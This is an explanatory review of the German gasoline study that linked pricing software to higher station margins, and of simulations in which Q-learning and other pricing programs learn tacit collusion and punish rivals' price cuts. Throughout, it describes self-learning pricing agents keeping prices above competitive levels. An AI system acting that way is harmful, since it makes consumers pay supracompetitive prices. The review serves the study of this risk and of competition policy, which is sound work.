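# The German gasoline study and simulations of algorithmic collusion

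## What the German gasoline study measured and found

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set or recommend prices. Firms have used such software for decades, at first to apply fixed rules. Newer products take in rivals' prices, sales, costs and the weather, and can change a price many times a day with little human involvement. Economists and competition authorities have asked whether rivals who use this software compete less and charge more than they otherwise would. The first evidence from a real market came from German gasoline stations, where the economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu linked the arrival of pricing software to higher profits per litre. Their article, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024.

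The study's main measure is the margin, which is the pump price, net of taxes, minus the wholesale price, in euro cents per litre. Higher margins may mean that stations have reached a supracompetitive price, one above what rivals would set if each maximised its own profit in a single round of competition. Such prices can result from tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without any agreement because each expects its rivals to punish a price cut. Suppose two stations on the same road charge the same price and one drops it by two cents. It wins customers until the other follows. If the other follows within minutes, the cut earns almost nothing, so both stations have a reason to leave the price where it was. Fast software could therefore help keep prices high. It could also raise margins by forecasting demand better, with no loss of competition, and much of the study's design is meant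 to distinguish between these two possibilities.

A January 2021 draft with the same title (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes the data and method in detail. The authors later revised how they identified users of the software, and some of the estimates changed.

### The market and the data

Since August 2013, German gas stations have had to report each price change within a minute to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, a federal body. Drivers can see the prices on websites, phone apps and car navigation systems. Regulators wanted to help drivers find cheap fuel, but the data also lets every station watch its competitors' prices.

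In 2015 Shell added a price-matching guarantee for holders of its loyalty card. Within 30 minutes, it matched the lowest price among the ten nearest stations. Dewenter and Schwalbe (2016) and Cabral and colleagues (2018) found that the guarantee quickly raised average prices. The gasoline study begins in January 2016, after both changes, and treats them as existing market conditions.

It is harder to date when the software arrived. The trade magazine *Tankstop* reported in December 2017 that German operators had been able to buy a product from the Danish firm a2i Systems since that summer. Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted it, but a2i told the four authors that it had never been active in Germany. *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022) describes the technology as "supposedly introduced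 in 2017".

The draft covers 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. Assad and colleagues averaged each station's weekday prices between 7am and 9pm for E5, the most common grade of gasoline. To get the margin, they subtracted taxes and the wholesale price at the nearest of eight refinery and storage areas. The margin averaged 8.3 cents, on a pump price of about €1.36.

### Inferring which stations adopted

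No public record shows which stations used pricing software, so the authors inferred it from behaviour. In the draft, they tracked three markers for each station each week: the number of price changes per day, the average size of a change, and the minutes between a price change by the nearest rival and the station's own next change. Vendors advertise rapid reaction to market conditions, and a station that adopts pricing software should show a sudden shift in these markers.

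To find the shift, the authors fitted a regression for a given station and marker, controlling for the crude oil price and allowing the marker to jump to a new level from a chosen week onward. They computed an F-statistic, which is larger the more the jump improves the fit. They repeated this for every week except those in the first and last 15% of the period. The week with the largest F-statistic is the structural break for that marker if the statistic exceeds a critical value.

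The authors tested 13,022 stations for a break in the number of price changes and found a significant one at 12,919. A single break is therefore weak evidence of adoption, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of its markers broke within four weeks of each other. This rule yielded 3,323 adopters, or about 21% of all stations, although the draft's introduction gives the share as approximately 30%. More than half of the adopters' break dates fell in the spring or summer of 2017, around the time the software reportedly went on sale.

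The published version uses a different set of markers. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary written while the study awaited publication, lists four: the number of daily price changes, the speed of response to competitors, the response to crude oil price shocks and the response to local weather. About 20% of stations have breaks in at least two of the four within four weeks. The share was almost the same in the draft, but the stations may differ a good deal, because 2,465 stations in the draft had matching breaks in the number and size of their price changes, and size is no longer a marker.

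### The instrument

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because stations that later adopted were already in denser areas in 2016 and faced slightly more competitors. They may also have had better managers, or have adopted in response to changes in local demand. An ordinary regression, with controls for each station's lasting characteristics and for each month, showed no visible effect of adoption on the average margin. The estimate was zero to the nearest tenth of a cent.

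The positive results all depend on an instrument, a variable that shifts adoption but is assumed to affect margins only through adoption. The authors used the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted by a given month. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters may strike a deal with a software supplier and then help its stations with training, support or the cost of new equipment, which makes a station more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to conditions in its own town. In the draft, when the share among the brand's other stations was ten percentage points higher, the station itself was 6.5 percentage points more likely to be an adopter. The regression then relates margins only to the part of adoption that the brand's share predicts.

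### Margins with and without rivals

If the software only forecast demand or tracked wholesale costs better, it should raise margins even at stations without rivals, whereas softer competition can raise margins only at stations with rivals. The study therefore compared stations by market structure, treating each five-digit postcode as a market. In the draft's data, 2,094 postcodes had one station and 1,307 had two.

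In the 2024 article, Assad and colleagues report that adoption raised margins only for stations with competitors. In markets of two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov put the average increase at about 15%. They report that margins were almost 40% higher in two- and three-station markets where every station adopted than in those where none did, which is consistent with earlier estimates of how much coordination raises gasoline margins. In the draft, most of the increase came a year or more after both stations had adopted, and these stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut within five minutes.

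Accounts of the study differ on the size of the effect. Assad and three coauthors reported a 28% increase in two-station markets in their 2020 Queen's University working paper. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), MSI's announcement of Ershov's July 2024 webinar on the study, gives 30% for markets with two or three stations.

| Version | Average rise in margins after adoption | Rise where every station adopted | Markets behind the last figure |
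|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2020 (Assad and others) | 9%, only in non-monopoly markets | 28% | two stations |
| Draft, January 2021 (Assad and colleagues) | 9% | 38% | two stations |
| Summary, June 2023 (Clark and Ershov) | about 15% | almost 40% | two or three stations |
| Webinar, July 2024 (MSI) | not stated | 30% | two or three stations |

Some of the changes between versions are known. The 2020 paper used prices for E10, which contains more ethanol than E5 and has a much smaller market share. The new markers and the three-station markets came after the 2021 draft. It is unclear why the webinar figure is lower than the one in the 2023 summary, and the journal article's abstract gives no percentages that would decide between them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) still repeats the 28% and 9% from 2020, omits the condition that both stations must adopt, and describes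 the results as strongly suggesting collusion.

### How precise the estimates are

All of the figures in the table for markets where every station adopted fit within the uncertainty of the draft's own estimate. For two-station markets, Assad and colleagues fitted an equation of this form:

margin = market effect + month effect + β₁ × One + β₂ × Both + controls + error

One equals 1 when exactly one of the two stations is an adopter, and Both equals 1 when both are. The market effect controls for lasting differences between markets, and the month effect controls for changes that all markets share. If the adoption shares of the two stations' brands are B₁ and B₂, the instrument for Both is B₁B₂, and the instrument for One is B₁(1 − B₂) + B₂(1 − B₁). For example, shares of 30% and 20% give 0.06 for Both and 0.38 for One.

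The draft's estimate of β₂ was 3.2 cents per litre, with a standard error of 1.2. The average margin in two-station markets without adopters was 8.36 cents, so 3.2 cents is an increase of 38%. The 95% confidence interval, 3.2 ± 1.96 × 1.2, runs from about 0.85 to 5.55 cents, or roughly 10% to 66% of the base margin. The draft therefore offers fairly good evidence that margins rose, but the size of the increase is poorly established.

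The interval is wide because few markets contribute to the estimate. Both stations adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets. In 69 of these, the second station adopted after the first, and in about 30 both became adopters in the same month. Of the remaining markets, 780 never had an adopter and 390 had only one.

With one adopter, the draft shows no detectable change. The estimate was −0.8 cents, with a standard error of 0.8. The interval runs from about −2.4 to +0.8 cents, so the result can't rule out an effect. A gain for the adopter could have offset a loss for its rival, but there was no significant change in the rival's margin.

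The contrast between stations with and without rivals is less clear than the headline result suggests. In the draft, adoption raised margins by 0.9 cents (standard error 0.2) for stations with a competitor in their postcode and by 0.3 cents (standard error 0.5) for those without. Only the first increase is statistically significant, but the difference between the two is 0.6 cents, with a standard error of about 0.54 if the groups are independent, so stations without rivals may have gained as much as the others.

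The contrast between monopolists and other stations is weaker still under a second definition of the market, which counts a station as a monopolist if it has no competitor within one kilometre. Under this definition, monopolists' margins also rose, by 0.7 cents compared with 0.9 for the rest. The study argues that the definition is too loose because it classes more than 6,000 stations as monopolists, compared with 2,323 under the postcode definition, and many of the extra ones probably have a competitor a little farther away. That is plausible in rural areas. The two-station result holds up better. Margins rose by 3.4 cents when both stations adopted algorithmic pricing in pairs that were within a kilometre of each other and had no third station in range. Only about 1,100 stations belong to a two-station market under both definitions, so the finding does not depend on one particular set of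 stations.

### Whether the breaks really mark software

A station's pricing can change abruptly for reasons other than new software. Shell's guarantee had already disturbed the market. Shell and Aral, the two largest brands, had also begun to raise prices around midday, and smaller brands followed. Shell and Aral stations account for over 40% of the 2016 breaks in the size of price changes.

Coincidence also accounts for some of the matching breaks. If two markers broke independently, with every week of the test period equally likely, their breaks would fall within four weeks of each other at roughly 8% of stations. The number and size of price changes broke together at about 19% of the stations tested, so chance could explain a fair minority of these matches but not most of them. The change in reaction time is also modest. At stations with a break in that marker, the average fell from 63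 minutes to 54, which is still slow for software that vendors promote as fast.

The authors tried stricter definitions of an adopter, and the station-level results held up well. For stations with rivals the increase stayed between 0.5 and 0.9 cents. The estimate for two-station markets was much less stable:

- With only the number and size of price changes as markers, it was 8.4 cents, which would double the margin.
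- With any two of the three markers breaking within two weeks instead of four, it was 5.9 cents.
- With matching breaks required in both E5 and diesel, it was 2.8 cents and no longer significant.

Assad and colleagues call the first two results quantitatively and qualitatively similar to their baseline, which is generous because the estimates are nearly two times and more than two and a half times the original. The diesel version is the most persuasive measure of adoption, because a station that changes how it prices two fuels at once has probably changed its system. But it leaves only about 30 markets with two adopters, too few for a precise estimate.

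A station might also look like an adopter merely because it reacts to a neighbour that has adopted. But 390 markets have only one adopter, which suggests that this doesn't usually happen. Dropping the 30 or so markets where both stations changed in the same month also gave much the same results.

They also argue that their figures are lower bounds, because the method must miss some adopters and so leave software users in the comparison group. That argument works for an ordinary regression but is doubtful for an instrumental one. The instrumental estimate is in effect the link between brand share and margins divided by the link between brand share and measured adoption. Random mislabelling weakens the second link, which makes the estimate larger.

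### Whether the instrument is sound

The more serious objection is that a brand's headquarters might change its pricing policy without buying any software, telling its stations to adjust prices more often and aim for higher margins. Many of its stations would show breaks at about the same time, the brand's measured adoption share would climb, and margins would rise. The instrument would then affect margins directly, contrary to the assumption behind it. The data cannot show how much control headquarters had, because they do not distinguish stations that a brand owns from those that independent operators run under its name.

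The study first responds by excluding the brands most likely to distort the result. The average increase for stations with rivals was 0.9 cents when markets where Shell was present were excluded, and 0.6 cents when Aral's stations were excluded. Excluding the 2016 data raised it to 1.9 cents, which the study attributes to the delay between adoption and higher margins. No single large brand seems to produce the result, but the checks do not rule out that several brands changed policy during 2017.

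Their second reply replaces the brand instrument with the speed and reliability of local broadband. Much of the software runs on remote servers and needs a good connection, and a pricing decision at headquarters should not affect a town's internet service. Adoption again raised margins, but by 5.1 cents, which is more than six times the main estimate and about 60% of the average margin. Broadband predicts adoption only weakly, and it may be related to other local changes that affect fuel prices. The check therefore supports the direction of the effect but is of little use for estimating its size. It could not be used for two-station markets, because neighbouring stations share the same broadband conditions.

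They also ran a placebo test, replacing the adoption share of the station's own brand with that of a different brand. The other brand's share did not predict adoption, which suggests that the main instrument captures something specific to each brand rather than just a nationwide trend. But a change in one brand's pricing policy would also be specific to that brand, so the test does not address the objection.

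Comparing markets gives a better answer. If headquarters had simply ordered higher margins, stations without rivals should have raised theirs too, and margins should have risen somewhat in two-station markets where only one station's brand had given that order. The estimates are evidence against both predictions, but neither is precise enough to rule them out. Records of which stations used which software, and when, would allow a much more direct test. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities in Germany and elsewhere collect these records through a census of gasoline pricing software.

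## Simulations of self-learning pricing and the field tests they inspired

The German price records show when each station changed its price, but not how any software chose the new one. To find out whether software could arrive at high prices on its own, economists have built simple pricing programs and let them compete in simulated markets. They are looking for autonomous collusion, which is tacit collusion that separate programs learn without instructions to collude and without communicating. In the best-known experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello found that their programs consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level. The German study then looked for the same behaviour at gas stations.

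### How the programs learn

In the main version, two programs each sold one product. The products were similar but not identical, so the firm with the higher price lost only some of its customers. In each period, both programs set their prices at the same time, choosing from 15 options that ranged from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The competitive price was about 47% above cost, and the monopoly markup was about twice that. The programs remembered only the two firms' prices from the previous period. They started with no knowledge of the market.

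Both programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps and updates an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. Here an action is a price, and a situation, or state, is the pair of prices from the period before. There are 225 such pairs and 15 possible prices to charge after each, so every program keeps a table of 3,375 values. After each period it updates one of them:

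Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [profit + δ · max Q(s′,a′)]

Q(s,a) is the estimated value of charging price a in state s. The program then moves to a new state, s′, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest value in its table for any price it could charge there. The learning rate α sets how far one new observation moves the estimate. The discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts relative to present profit.

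In the main version, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. Suppose a price has an estimated value of 4.0. The program charges it, earns a profit of 0.25 and reaches a state whose best value is 4.2. The new observation is worth 0.25 + 0.95 × 4.2 = 4.24, and the updated value is 0.85 × 4.0 + 0.15 × 4.24 = 4.036. Estimated future profits account for 3.99 of the 4.24. A price cut that earns a lot today can therefore lose value in the table if it leads to states where the program earns little, which is how a program can learn that undercutting doesn't pay.

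The program sometimes picks a price at random, because it would never learn about the other prices if it always charged the one with the highest value. The probability of a random choice in period t is e^(−βt), where β sets how quickly the probability falls. With the main value of β, 0.000004, the probability starts at 100% and falls to about 67% after 100,000 periods, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million.

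Because both programs are learning, each faces a rival whose behaviour keeps changing, and no general theorem guarantees that they will settle down. Calvano and colleagues treated a run as finished when neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Nearly all runs met this criterion, taking between about 400,000 periods and several million, depending on the amount of exploration. The average was 850,000 periods in the middle of the exploration range.

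### How far prices rose

To measure the outcome, the team defined a profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (joint-monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 at competition and 1 when the firms earn as much as a joint monopoly. Its average over 1,000 runs was between 0.70 and 0.90 for all 10,000 combinations of α and β, and 0.85 in the main version. The coarse price grid explains only a little of this, because two programs that both charged the grid price just above the competitive price would score about 0.12.

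The gain fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Some of this reflects poorer learning, since the table grows to about 50,000 values with three firms and more than 750,000 with four. When the team gave three programs more time to explore, the gain came close to 0.75. Random swings in demand lowered the two-firm figure to 0.80 or 0.70, depending on their size. The largest drop, to below 0.60, came when an extra competitor entered and left the market at random.

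The team did not test lasting changes in a single firm's costs or demand. Such changes could make collusion harder, because when a rival lowers its price, a program cannot distinguish undercutting from a response to lower costs.

High profits alone do not establish collusion, since programs that have learned badly might also charge too much. The team therefore removed the conditions that collusion needs. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot punish a rival, and their profit gain was small. Punishment does not deter programs that give little weight to future profits, and with δ at 0.35 the gain was only 0.16. The same learning method thus led to nearly competitive prices when collusion could not work.

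The more direct evidence comes from forced price cuts. After a run had finished, the team made one program cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period, and then let both programs follow what they had learned. The other program cut its price in the next period. Both prices then rose gradually, and in most cases returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The initial cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time, and typically reduced the program's discounted profits by 3% to 4%.

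From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. After a small cut, both programs went below the forced price. This makes sense as a punishment, whereas a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not do it.

In about half of the main runs, each program had learned the best response to the other. In the rest, the programs came close, and the average loss across all runs was 0.2%. The high prices did not depend on large, easily corrected mistakes, though some economists still doubt that the programs were genuinely colluding.

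### Simulations closer to a gasoline market

Gas stations change their prices at different times. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2018), two programs likewise take turns setting prices, so each reacts to the price its rival is currently charging. The products are identical, and the cheaper firm wins every customer. For a November 2020 revision, Klein ran 1,000 simulations of 500,000 periods each, with seven possible prices. In 667 of them, the programs reached a collusive equilibrium, in which profits were above the competitive benchmark and neither program could gain by changing its strategy. Of these, 241 ended at the monopoly price. In those 241 runs, a forced price cut made prices spiral down and then jump back up.

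When Klein allowed 25 prices, profits stayed high, but the programs hardly ever reached an equilibrium. Prices fell in many small steps until one program made a large increase, and then the small cuts began again. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth price cycle and have often observed it in gasoline markets. Within each run, the same program always made the costly increase, while its rival benefited.

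Siegieda (2026) simulated the same kind of turn-taking market in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion* and argues that average prices and profits hide a variety of distinct prices and cycles. The German margins are monthly averages, so they would look the same whether a market had a steady high price or a price that cycled around that level.

Real markets also contain human price setters. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, a draft for the *Economic Journal*, compared markets of humans, markets of programs and mixed markets. In each round, firms chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheapest firm if it charged 4 or less. The competitive price was 1 and the monopoly price was 4. The 313 participants earned real money based on their profits. The programs had learned their strategies beforehand by playing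 against other programs, and did not change them when playing against humans.

Two-firm markets with two programs were more collusive than those with two humans, while prices in markets with one program and one human were similar to those in all-human markets. This resembles the German result, in which margins rose only where both stations adopted pricing software. In three-firm markets, a single program made the market more competitive than an all-human one. Prices could exceed the human level only when most firms used a program, mainly against inexperienced players.

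Werner chose the program for the mixed markets by criteria a firm might use. It had to be profitable, hard to exploit and able to return to high prices after a disruption. A different program might have done worse. Because the chosen program's strategy was fixed from the first round, the experiment can help explain which German markets saw higher margins, but not why the increase would take a year.

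### The German tests

In their January 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues reasoned that software learning to collude should have little effect on margins at first and raise them later. They also expected it to respond to rivals' price cuts. They tested these predictions in two-station markets, using the same brand instrument. The table gives the estimated change when both stations had adopted the software, with standard errors in brackets.

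| Outcome | First 6 months | Months 7–12 | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, cents per litre | 0.6 (0.4) | 1.2 (0.6) | 3.9 (1.8) |
| Chance of matching a price cut within five minutes, percentage points | 6.2 (2.3) | 7.9 (2.9) | 22.7 (10.3) |
| Chance of matching a price increase within five minutes, percentage points | −3.8 (2.1) | −5.3 (2.7) | −15.3 (9.3) |
| Share of days with undercutting, percentage points | −3.1 (2.4) | −6.3 (2.8) | −21.3 (10.2) |

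"Matching" here means only that the second station moved its price in the same direction. Only the last of the three margin estimates is significant at the usual 5% level. With one adopter, margins did not change in any of the three periods.

The delay is uncertain because the data do not establish that margins rose further after the first year. The last margin estimate has a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 7.4 cents. It is 2.7 cents higher than the estimate for months 7 to 12, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.9 cents if the two estimates are independent. The last column also includes only markets where both stations had adopted by about a year before the data end, and those early markets may have differed from the rest.

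Assad and colleagues argue that the delay before margins rose is evidence against the explanation that the software simply failed to learn to compete, because that failure would have raised margins at once. They also point out that vitamin cartels, a Canadian bread cartel and Australian gasoline retailers took a long time to raise their prices. Those examples make slow collusion plausible, but they involve people. The gradual rise in German margins could equally have come from managers who learned how their rivals' new systems behaved and adjusted their own settings.

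The evidence on price cuts is stronger. Over the whole period after both stations adopted, a station became 18 percentage points more likely to follow a rival's cut within five minutes, with a standard error of 7. Stations did not become more likely to follow price increases; that estimate was −11 points, with a standard error of 8. The average gap between the two stations' prices did not change, so both seem to have raised their prices by similar amounts.

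To measure undercutting, the study labelled one station in each market as the more expensive one for the month and counted the days on which it was cheaper than its rival. In markets without adopters, this happened on about 10% of days. After both stations adopted, the share fell by an estimated 13 percentage points, which is more than the original 10%. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of about half a point. The estimate is too imprecise to support more than a probable decline, although Assad and colleagues conclude that undercutting disappears.

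### Whether the timing matches

Assad and colleagues connect the German delay with the simulations by noting that profits in the main experiment barely change for more than 500,000 periods. They reason that this is at least a year if a period lasts a few minutes.

The comparison with the German delay depends on the length of a period. If a period is one minute, 500,000 periods last about 347 days, which fits the delay well. If it is five minutes, they last almost five years. But a program learns from the results of the prices it sets, so the time between price changes is arguably a better measure. Stations with a structural break in the number of price changes made about nine changes a day afterwards. At that rate, 500,000 periods last about 152 years.

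Profits also follow a different path in the simulation. They start fairly high because the programs begin with random prices, which are above the competitive level on average. No gas station would set random prices for months. After allowing for the random prices, Calvano and colleagues found that profits began to rise very soon, though only modestly at first.

Training the software before its release could shorten the wait. To see how much of the learning carries over, the team paired each trained program with a new opponent and switched off exploration. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what the programs had learned worked only with their old partner. They then adapted in less than a tenth of the original time, although the gain ended somewhat lower. But even 50,000 periods would take about 15 years at nine price changes a day.

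Basic Q-learning by gasoline stations therefore cannot explain a one-year delay unless its periods were very short. *Artificial Collusion*, an article in *Management Science*, likewise finds that Q-learning learns collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's objective. Commercial software could use faster methods, such as updating many related values at once. Klein offers Q-learning only as a proof of concept and doubts that firms rely on it alone, but Werner cites a pricing system at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that uses a form of Q-learning.

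Assad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure what kind of algorithms the German stations used, or whether owners handed over their pricing decisions completely. The most detailed public description of a gasoline pricing product is of software from a2i Systems, which denies having been active in Germany. The software uses a neural network to predict results from prices, sales, traffic and other data. The description does not mention Q-learning or deliberate experiments with prices, and Assad and colleagues consider the software closer to passive learning from past data. Passive learners that maximise only their immediate profit cannot reach collusion, as Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1990, although a program that plans a sequence of prices might.

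Both teams later wrote a joint review, *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), with Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest. They describe self-learning software as both a possible source of efficiency and a cause for concern. They present autonomous collusion as a risk, which is more cautious than treating the German margins as proof that it has happened.

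### Whether matching a price cut is punishment

Assad and colleagues suggest that the German algorithms learned not to undercut each other because their rivals matched every price cut. A station that matches its rival only copies the new price, but the punishment in the simulations was about equally large whatever the size of the original cut, so a small cut drew a much larger one. Prices then stayed low for several periods before both programs returned to the old level.

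Matching also requires no learning. A programmer can write a rule that makes a station follow any price cut within five minutes, and Shell's price guarantee had already promised something similar to its loyalty-card holders. Such a rule would explain why matching increased within six months of adoption, before margins had clearly risen. Ordinary competition can also produce the same sequence, because stations respond to one another's cuts in the falling part of an Edgeworth cycle.

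Some of the increase may come from how the study identified adopters. Reaction time was one of its three markers, so stations that began to respond faster were more likely to count as adopters. This does not explain why they became more likely to follow price cuts but not price increases, which remains the best evidence that these stations had changed how they competed.

A closer test would measure how far the second station cut its price, how long both prices stayed low and whether they returned to their earlier level. Larger cuts followed by a recovery would look much more like the simulated punishment. The German price records could support such a test even without information about the software.

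## Doubts that independent algorithms collude in practice

Before the main simulations appeared in journals, some economists already doubted that separate pricing programs could learn to collude. Later critics asked whether the programs in those simulations had learned to punish price cuts or had just learned badly.

### Schwalbe's argument and the first replies

Schwalbe (2018), in *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion*, argued that legal scholars were wrong to assume that algorithmic collusion is exceptionally easy. Economists had found in laboratory markets, where people play the part of firms, that exchanging information is essential to collusion when there are more than two firms. Computer scientists had found that programs do not cooperate as quickly or easily as legal scholars assumed. Some had shown that programs can learn to communicate, but only in limited ways. Schwalbe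 concluded that algorithmic collusion was "not a particularly relevant competitive concern at present".

The laboratory evidence is about markets with more than two firms, while the clearest German result comes from markets with exactly two stations. The laboratory evidence therefore casts more doubt on broad predictions about pricing software than on the German finding.

Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steven Tadelis also questioned whether two neural networks would settle on the same way to collude. Many combinations of strategies can keep prices high in a repeated market. Fast software may help firms enforce one of these combinations, but separate programs must first arrive at the same one.

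Klein (2020), in *(Mis)understanding Algorithmic Collusion*, replied that programs can learn to collude by trial and error, as the Q-learning simulations had shown. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, also pointed to their simulations, which included markets of three and four firms.

In their reply, Calvano and colleagues concede that the difficulty of coordinating often limits collusion more than slow punishment does, and that the German study cannot identify the mechanism behind the higher margins because it has data on prices but not on strategies. Klein's reply concedes that immediate concern about fully autonomous collusion would be overblown, since the programs need a stable market and many periods of costly experiments. Schwalbe reached a similar conclusion, also about the present. But Klein thinks engineers can probably overcome these obstacles.

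### Learning time

In the 2022 working paper version of *Artificial Collusion*, Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel explain why Q-learning takes so long. They allowed each program only two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one, which leaves 256 possible pairs of strategies, few enough to check them all. Two strategies can sustain high prices when both firms use them. "Grim trigger" charges the high price until either firm cuts its price, and the low price forever after. "Win-stay-lose-shift" charges the high price if both firms charged the same price in the last period and the low price otherwise, so it can recover from a price cut.

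Neither win-stay-lose-shift nor grim trigger works against a rival that often picks its price at random, because random prices do not punish undercutting. With the settings in the paper, win-stay-lose-shift became an equilibrium only after 12,308 periods, when the probability of a random choice had fallen to about 29%. Both programs then had to try the high price by chance, several times and at about the same time, before each estimated that it was profitable. In 1,000 runs, 41% ended with both programs using win-stay-lose-shift and 2.4% with both using grim trigger. About 53% ended in pairs of strategies that were not equilibria. When the probability of a random choice fell ten times faster, the share of runs that reached a collusive equilibrium dropped from 46% to 16%.

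Experimenting with prices also costs money. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) points out that simulated firms can explore indefinitely, whereas a real firm with the resulting losses would often go bankrupt or replace its managers.

Better algorithms have since reduced the time needed to reach collusion. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a method called soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks to estimate the value of all prices at once. One observation therefore also improves the estimates for similar prices. The method also adjusts how much it experiments as it learns. Two such programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning. In 36% of tests, the learned punishment made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Where it did not, a cut typically raised profits by only hundredths of a percent.

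Frick's 50,000 periods would take about six years at one price change an hour, day and night, and about 15 years at nine changes a day. Most of the German increase came a year or more after both stations adopted the software. To explain a one-year delay, the German software would have had to learn roughly 6 to 15 times faster than Frick's. The objection that algorithms learn too slowly is much weaker than it was in 2020, but it still applies to gasoline.

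Firms could also train a program in a simulated market before using it. *Artificial Collusion* cites Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), who found that collusion broke down when trained programs moved from the training environment to the market. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an experiment that avoids this problem by giving participants a program that has finished learning and no longer changes its strategy. A competitor then does better by colluding with the program than by undercutting it and being punished. But a firm that knowingly buys such a program has chosen a collusive strategy, so the collusion is no longer fully autonomous. Such a program would also probably not need a year to raise margins, since it has already learned its strategy.

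### Changing markets

Most simulated programs face the same costs, customers and competitors throughout. Klein accepts that a program may have to learn again when a rival enters or leaves or when demand shifts. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, argues more broadly that simple simulated markets let economists use simple algorithms, which avoid many of the problems engineers meet in real applications. In a real market, for example, a program may need to estimate the demand its rivals face. Otherwise it could punish a rival for responding to a drop in demand and set off a price war.

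*Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* (Ballestero 2021) answered part of this objection by adding fluctuating costs to Klein's turn-taking model. The programs still reached prices above the competitive level. But a program can adapt to costs that fluctuate in a regular pattern, whereas much of what it has learned may become useless when a new competitor enters the market.

Gasoline is an easier case than most because neighbouring stations pay similar wholesale prices and can see each other's pump prices within minutes. Software could therefore often tell whether a rival's price cut followed a fall in costs. But using that information would slow basic Q-learning. If the program in the main simulation also had to distinguish ten levels of wholesale cost, its table would grow from 3,375 values to 33,750.

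### Dependence on the program's design

In most simulations, every firm uses the same program. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes this as a general limitation of the research. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the programs start at the same moment, with the same settings and the same list of possible prices, although a firm could do better with a simple alternative rule. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue that this much synchronisation suggests firms would need an explicit cartel agreement. Their argument is too strong for firms that buy standard software, which could end up with similar settings without an agreement.

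Results also depend on how a program updates its estimates. Ordinary Q-learning revises only the value of the price it has just charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested a "synchronous" version, which also calculates what every other price would have earned and revises all the values. Prices were lower, but researchers describe the result differently. *Artificial Collusion* reports that the synchronous version led to competitive prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, report that collusion still emerged where it was feasible, even though the programs were told to expect rivals to compete.

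It is also unclear whether more advanced software colludes more. According to *Artificial Collusion*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov found that greater sophistication led programs to defect to competitive prices. Frick's programs, however, are more sophisticated than Q-learning and learned to collude faster. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, reports little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. The simulations therefore cannot show how likely collusion was at German stations unless we know what software the stations used.

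### High prices from faulty learning

A program may keep its price high because its rival would punish a cut, or because it has never learned that a cut would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues call the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious collusion. Consumers pay too much in both cases, but spurious collusion should disappear if the programs learn better.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found high prices even among programs that had no memory or were set to maximise only current profit, for which collusion cannot be an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues traced this to how the programs explored. At the start, the programs greatly overestimated the value of every price. Each time a program tried a price, it earned less than it had estimated, lowered its estimate and moved on to another, until the estimates matched the actual payoffs. It might then never go back to a price that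 had done badly early on, even if its rival had since changed its behaviour.

To test this explanation, they simulated two firms with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Programs without memory that started with inflated estimates settled on prices well above cost. When these programs explored at random instead, prices almost always fell to about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Programs that explored at random, remembered the last period and gave enough weight to future profits earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit, and they punished forced price cuts. This is good evidence that the 2020 results did not come from inflated starting estimates.

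Critics still question whether the punishments are real. *Artificial Collusion* shows that non-collusive strategies can also produce a price drop followed by a recovery. Epivent and Lambin noticed that programs punish a rival for raising its price as well as for cutting it, which seems pointless if the aim is to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues reply that this is still collusion, because grim trigger also punishes price increases, but they admit that the behavior is puzzling. Since programs without memory or any weight on future profits priced competitively under random exploration, punishment probably explains many, though not necessarily all, of the high prices in the main simulations.

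### Faulty learning and the German delay

Assad and colleagues see the German delay as evidence against faulty learning. Their reasoning works only if the software began by charging too much. A station installing new software would more likely start from its current prices, and prices could then rise in several models of faulty learning.

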